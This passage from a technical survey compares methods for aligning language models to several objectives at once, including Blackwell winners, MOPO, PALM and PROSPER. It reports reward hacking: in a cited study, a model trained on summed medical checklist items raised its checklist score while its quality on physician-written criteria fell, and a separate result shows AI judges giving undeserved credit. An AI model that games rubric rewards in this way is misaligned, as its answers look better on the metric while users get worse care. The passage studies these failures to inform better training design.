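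Their algorithm closely follows Blackwell's method for repeated games. In each round it trains a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, averages that policy's reward vector with those from earlier rounds, and sets the next weights to point from this average toward the nearest acceptable vector. It outputs an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Averaging policies failed for win rates because a comparator could exploit the average. Averaging works here because there is no comparator, and a mixture's expected reward on each objective is the average of its members' rewards. However, each objective must have a reward, so the method can't represent preference cycles within an objective.

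In practice, Xiong and Singh avoid training a new model in every round by combining the output probabilities of models already trained for each objective. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights and p = 0.5, this method's distance from the target set was 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods based on weighted sums. For harmlessness and humour, it roughly tied with the better of those two methods at three of five weightings. Only Xiong and Singh's method is designed to minimise this distance, so the results show that the algorithm works but don't show whether users prefer its responses.

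### One main objective with floors

A developer may care most about one objective and want the others only to be good enough. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO), maximise the win rate on the main objective while requiring a minimum win rate on each of the others. (Xiong and Singh's algorithm has the same abbreviation.) Both are win rates against one fixed policy μ, the source of the responses in the dataset. MOPO works directly from pairwise comparisons on each objective, without fitting rewards. If objective 1 is the main one, the solution has the form

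$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\Big[P^1(y \succ \mu) + \sum_{k \geq 2}\lambda_k P^k(y \succ \mu)\Big]\Big)$$

where τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. This is a weighted sum of win rates, but training sets the weights λ, raising one whenever its objective is below the floor.

The floors guarantee an objective's win rate only against μ. Suppose A always wins on accuracy, B always wins on brevity, and μ produces each half the time. With accuracy as the main objective, a floor of 0.4 on brevity and a negligible penalty, MOPO produces A 70% of the time. It wins 60% of comparisons with μ on accuracy and exactly 40% on brevity. Against a policy that always produces B, however, it wins only 15% of comparisons on brevity. If the brevity floor were 0.8, MOPO would have no solution, since even a policy that always produces B wins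 only 75% of comparisons with μ on brevity. A Blackwell winner would still exist in that case.

The floors also apply to win rates averaged over prompts, so a policy can meet a safety floor of 0.5 by winning 90% of comparisons on half the prompts and 10% on the rest. Because nobody knows suitable floors in advance, the practical algorithm keeps resetting them to a fixed fraction of the policy's recent win rates, so they slow a decline without necessarily stopping it. If that fraction is 0.9, a win rate of 0.60 sets a floor of 0.54, and a drop to 0.54 then lowers the floor to 0.486.

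In a test with three reward models, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. This was a much better balance than training on helpfulness alone, which scored 0.76, −0.42 and −0.23 respectively. PARM, a competing method that adjusts to weights supplied by the user, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. MOPO and PARM have the same lowest score, so a developer who cared only about the worst objective would have no reason to prefer either.

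MOPO still works when preferences are cyclic, but it doesn't account for the cycles. It scores each response on each objective by its win rate against μ. Zhang and colleagues object that this reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning with several rewards.

### Families of models

The methods so far produce one policy for everyone. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, instead build a small portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting of a fixed set of rewards. Their algorithm, PALM, lays a grid over the possible weightings. It trains a model for a grid point only if it can't show that an existing model is good enough there, and it removes redundant models at the end. For d objectives and tolerances μ and α, the portfolio contains at most

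$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

models. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, some model reaches at least 80% of the best possible value for any weighting, minus an allowance that depends on the size of the rewards and the penalty. The limit is then about 560 models for two objectives and 230,000 for three. The search trains far fewer than this, but the formula shows why long checklists are difficult for portfolios.

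Another option is a single model that takes the weights from its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) trains such a model, MAESTRO, mostly on the weightings where it currently performs worst. MAESTRO achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of the paper's tasks with about nine GPU-hours of training, less than half of what any rival needed.

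MAESTRO and PROSPER both train against an opponent that chooses the weights, but MAESTRO's policy receives the weights before it responds. When accuracy and brevity conflict, it can produce A for a user who wants accuracy and B for one who wants brevity. This is better than any single policy when people want different things, but it works poorly for safety because a user could set the weight on harmlessness to zero.

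Both methods use rewards and weighted sums, so neither represents cycles, and more weightings don't help when no weighting selects a compromise response.

| Method | What it takes in | What it guarantees | Cycles within an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | Rewards and weights | No gain on one objective without a loss on another | Lost |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Comparisons by identified users | Highest average reward for the worst-off group | Lost |
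| Projection | Comparisons on each objective, target set | Average rewards close to the target | Lost |
| MOPO | Comparisons on each objective, floors | Best main win rate against a fixed policy, with floors met on average | Ignored |
| PALM | Reward functions | A nearly optimal model for every weighting | Lost |
| MAESTRO | Reward functions | No comparable bound for a trained model | Lost |
| Blackwell winner | Win rates on each objective, target set | Smallest distance from the target against the worst comparator | Kept |

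### Easy points and critical failures

The main argument against weighted sums is that a response can make up for a critical failure with easy points. Suppose a medical checklist gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of six minor items. A response with only the emergency advice gets 10, and one with everything else gets 12.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models learn to exploit this. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical checklist items raised its score on similar checklists from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that training never used, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

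The incentive to name relevant items without discussing them was visible before training. Across 300 medical cases, adding just the name of a relevant item to the untrained model's answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Summation explains only part of the damage. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when a response met them all, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Shortening the responses by 42% made almost no difference. The paper's method, ProRubric, groups the criteria and adds conditions that cancel a group's credit. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model. The harm also depended on the subject. Two AI judges that were not given a checklist preferred the untrained model's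 medical answers, but clearly preferred the trained model's writing and, by a smaller margin, its dialogue.

A worst-case rule removes the incentive to gain points on easy items as long as the emergency advice is the policy's weakest item, but it doesn't distinguish critical items from minor ones. Suppose one response always wins on the emergency advice, another always wins on a reminder to drink water, and the model can't produce a response that does both. With equal thresholds of 1/2, the Blackwell winner gives the emergency advice only half the time. Lowering the threshold for the reminder to 0.1 raises that share to 90%. A developer who wants critical items to come first therefore has to set the thresholds or weights to prioritize them.

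### When one objective is faulty

The worst-case rule is vulnerable to a single bad objective. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time on each of ten objectives, but a faulty judge reverses the results on one, so A appears to win only 10% of the time there. Under averaging, A still wins 82% of comparisons overall, and the best policy still always produces A.

Suppose a policy produces A with probability a. Its score on each of the nine sound objectives is lowest against A, at 0.1 + 0.4a. Its score on the faulty objective is lowest against B, at 0.5 − 0.4a. The smaller of these two scores is largest when a is 1/2, where both are 0.3, so the Blackwell winner with equal thresholds is a 50–50 mix. It gives users the worse response half the time because one of the ten objectives is faulty. The mix would be the same with ninety-nine sound objectives and one faulty one. The penalty on the comparator doesn't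 help either if the reference policy produces A and B equally often, because the MaxEntBW is then the 50–50 mix for every β.

The tenth objective could instead be sound and important. If it measures safety and the judge is right, averaging selects a response that nearly always loses on safety. The win rates are the same in both cases, so the choice between the rules depends partly on how much the developer trusts the judge on each objective.

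AI judges can make serious mistakes on individual criteria. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent. The checklist required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gave it full credit. To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.

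Such errors can change what a model learns. GRPO, a common training algorithm, rewards a response based on how it compares with other responses to the same prompt. Fan and Yoon found that correcting one undeserved award could make the algorithm discourage a response it had been encouraging. In their training runs, the reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell.

These judges graded one response at a time. A judge that compares two responses might detect that only one contains the required advice, so the error rates may not carry over to PROSPER. If a judge gives every response undeserved credit on a criterion, all responses tie at 1/2 and the criterion has no effect under a worst-case rule, which hides the failure. A reversed objective, by contrast, can take over half of the output.

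A rule between averaging and the worst case would reduce the second risk. Suppose the developer maximises the average of the policy's two lowest scores. In the example with ten objectives, always producing A then guarantees 0.5, because its score of 0.1 against B on the faulty objective is averaged with 0.9 on a sound one. PROSPER's derivation would still hold, since the opponent would pick the worst pair of objectives instead of the worst one. Checking all 45 pairs requires no extra judging at that step. Zhang and colleagues don't test such a variant. The rule would mask a real failure on a single objective, and it would not protect against two faulty ones.

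MaxMin-RLHF has the same risk with people. It is designed to protect a small group as much as a large one, but the small group could consist of careless or malicious annotators.

### Satisfying every objective only on average

A win rate averages over responses, so a policy can do reasonably well on every objective even if each of its responses fails one. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the checklist requires the dose and a warning about side effects. Policy 1 gives only the dose half the time and only the warning the other half. Policy 2 gives both 40% of the time and neither 60% of the time. If two responses tie on an item when both include it or both omit it, and a tie counts as half a win, policy 1 has a 55% win rate against policy 2 on each item, even though it never gives a complete answer.

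This affects most of the methods in the table. Xiong and Singh's algorithm returns a mixture of policies by design, and MOPO's floors let a good response to one user make up for a bad response to another. ProRubric's grouping is an exception, because all the criteria in a group must hold in the same response.

A developer can apply the same remedy to a Blackwell winner by adding an objective that measures whether a response contains both the dose and the warning. Policy 2 wins 70% of comparisons on that objective. But the developer has to know in advance which items belong together, and adding every possible combination would make the list of objectives enormous.

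Forbidding mixtures would lead to worse results in some cases, such as the conflict between accuracy and brevity, where each response on its own has a worst score of 0. A mixture may do little for a user who gets one response, but it can help someone who asks many questions, because their good and bad responses on each objective can balance out over time.

### Duplicated objectives

AI-written checklists often contain two versions of the same item, which can change the result of a weighted sum. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time on accuracy, and B beats A 70% of the time on brevity. With equal weights, A's average win rate is 55%. If the checklist also asks whether the response is "concise", and the judge treats this exactly like brevity, A's average falls to 47% and B wins.

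The Blackwell winner produces A 60% of the time with or without the copy, because repeating a number doesn't change the minimum. A second floor on the same objective doesn't affect MOPO either. ProRubric is less robust because it adds up the weights of the criteria in each group, so a duplicate gives its group more weight.

In practice the advantage over weighted sums is smaller, because judges are noisy. If two objectives have the same true score and the developer estimates each with independent errors, each has the lowest estimate half the time. If one objective is listed twice and each copy is judged separately, one of its copies has the lowest estimate two thirds of the time, so PROSPER trains on that objective more often. Merging objectives whose verdicts nearly always agree would help both PROSPER and weighted sums.

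Adding an objective that doesn't duplicate an existing one affects the worst case more than an average. In an equally weighted sum, an eleventh objective gets a weight of 1/11. Under the worst-case rule, it can determine the policy by itself, and it can never raise the best achievable worst-case score.

### Where the value judgements go

Replacing weights with a worst-case rule still requires deciding what matters most, because someone must choose which objectives to list. Leaving safety off the list removes all protection for it, and adding a trivial objective gives that objective the same standing as safety. The penalty β can also determine whether the winner is a compromise response or a mixture of two extremes.

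Other methods have their own versions of this problem. A developer using MOPO must choose the main objective. Xiong and Singh suggest learning the weights from how often people name an objective as the biggest difference between two responses. These weights could reflect what people notice rather than what they value, though the method is meant to correct for the size of each difference. The required level c must still come from people or tuning.

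Weights are at least visible, but their effects are hard to predict. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness chooses weights of 0.75 and 0.25, but gets a model that doesn't behave as intended. They propose letting people compare finished models instead of choosing numbers. Agnihotri and colleagues likewise ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice.

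A minimum win rate is easier to interpret, provided the developer specifies the opponent. A manager or regulator could understand and check a requirement such as "wins at least 40% of safety comparisons with the current model". A target set can express such a requirement, but PROSPER as published can't, because it uses no thresholds and its comparator changes during training.

### The cost of judging

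Scoring every objective separately takes many calls to the judge. For one prompt with a five-item checklist, PROSPER needs 20 comparisons to find the worst item. In the published experiments, it then compares four training responses with two reference responses on that item, which adds eight comparisons. With ten grades per comparison, the total is 280 calls, or 480 for a ten-item checklist.

RLCF, the checklist-based baseline, uses no fewer calls in its published form, at 250 with five items and 500 with ten. But the number of calls grows more slowly with the number of responses when each response is scored separately. Grading eight responses ten times on five items takes 400 calls, while comparing every pair of them takes 1,400. For sixteen responses, the figures are 800 and 6,000.

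Judging takes up most of PROSPER's computing time. A developer could save much of that time by asking the judge for one verdict on the whole checklist, which takes 120 calls per prompt regardless of the number of items, but the judge would then combine the objectives by an unknown rule. A trained preference model that predicts the verdict on each item would also save computing time, and it could still represent cycles. Its predictions would become less reliable as the policy's responses moved away from those in the model's training data, so the developer would still need some new verdicts from the judge in each round.
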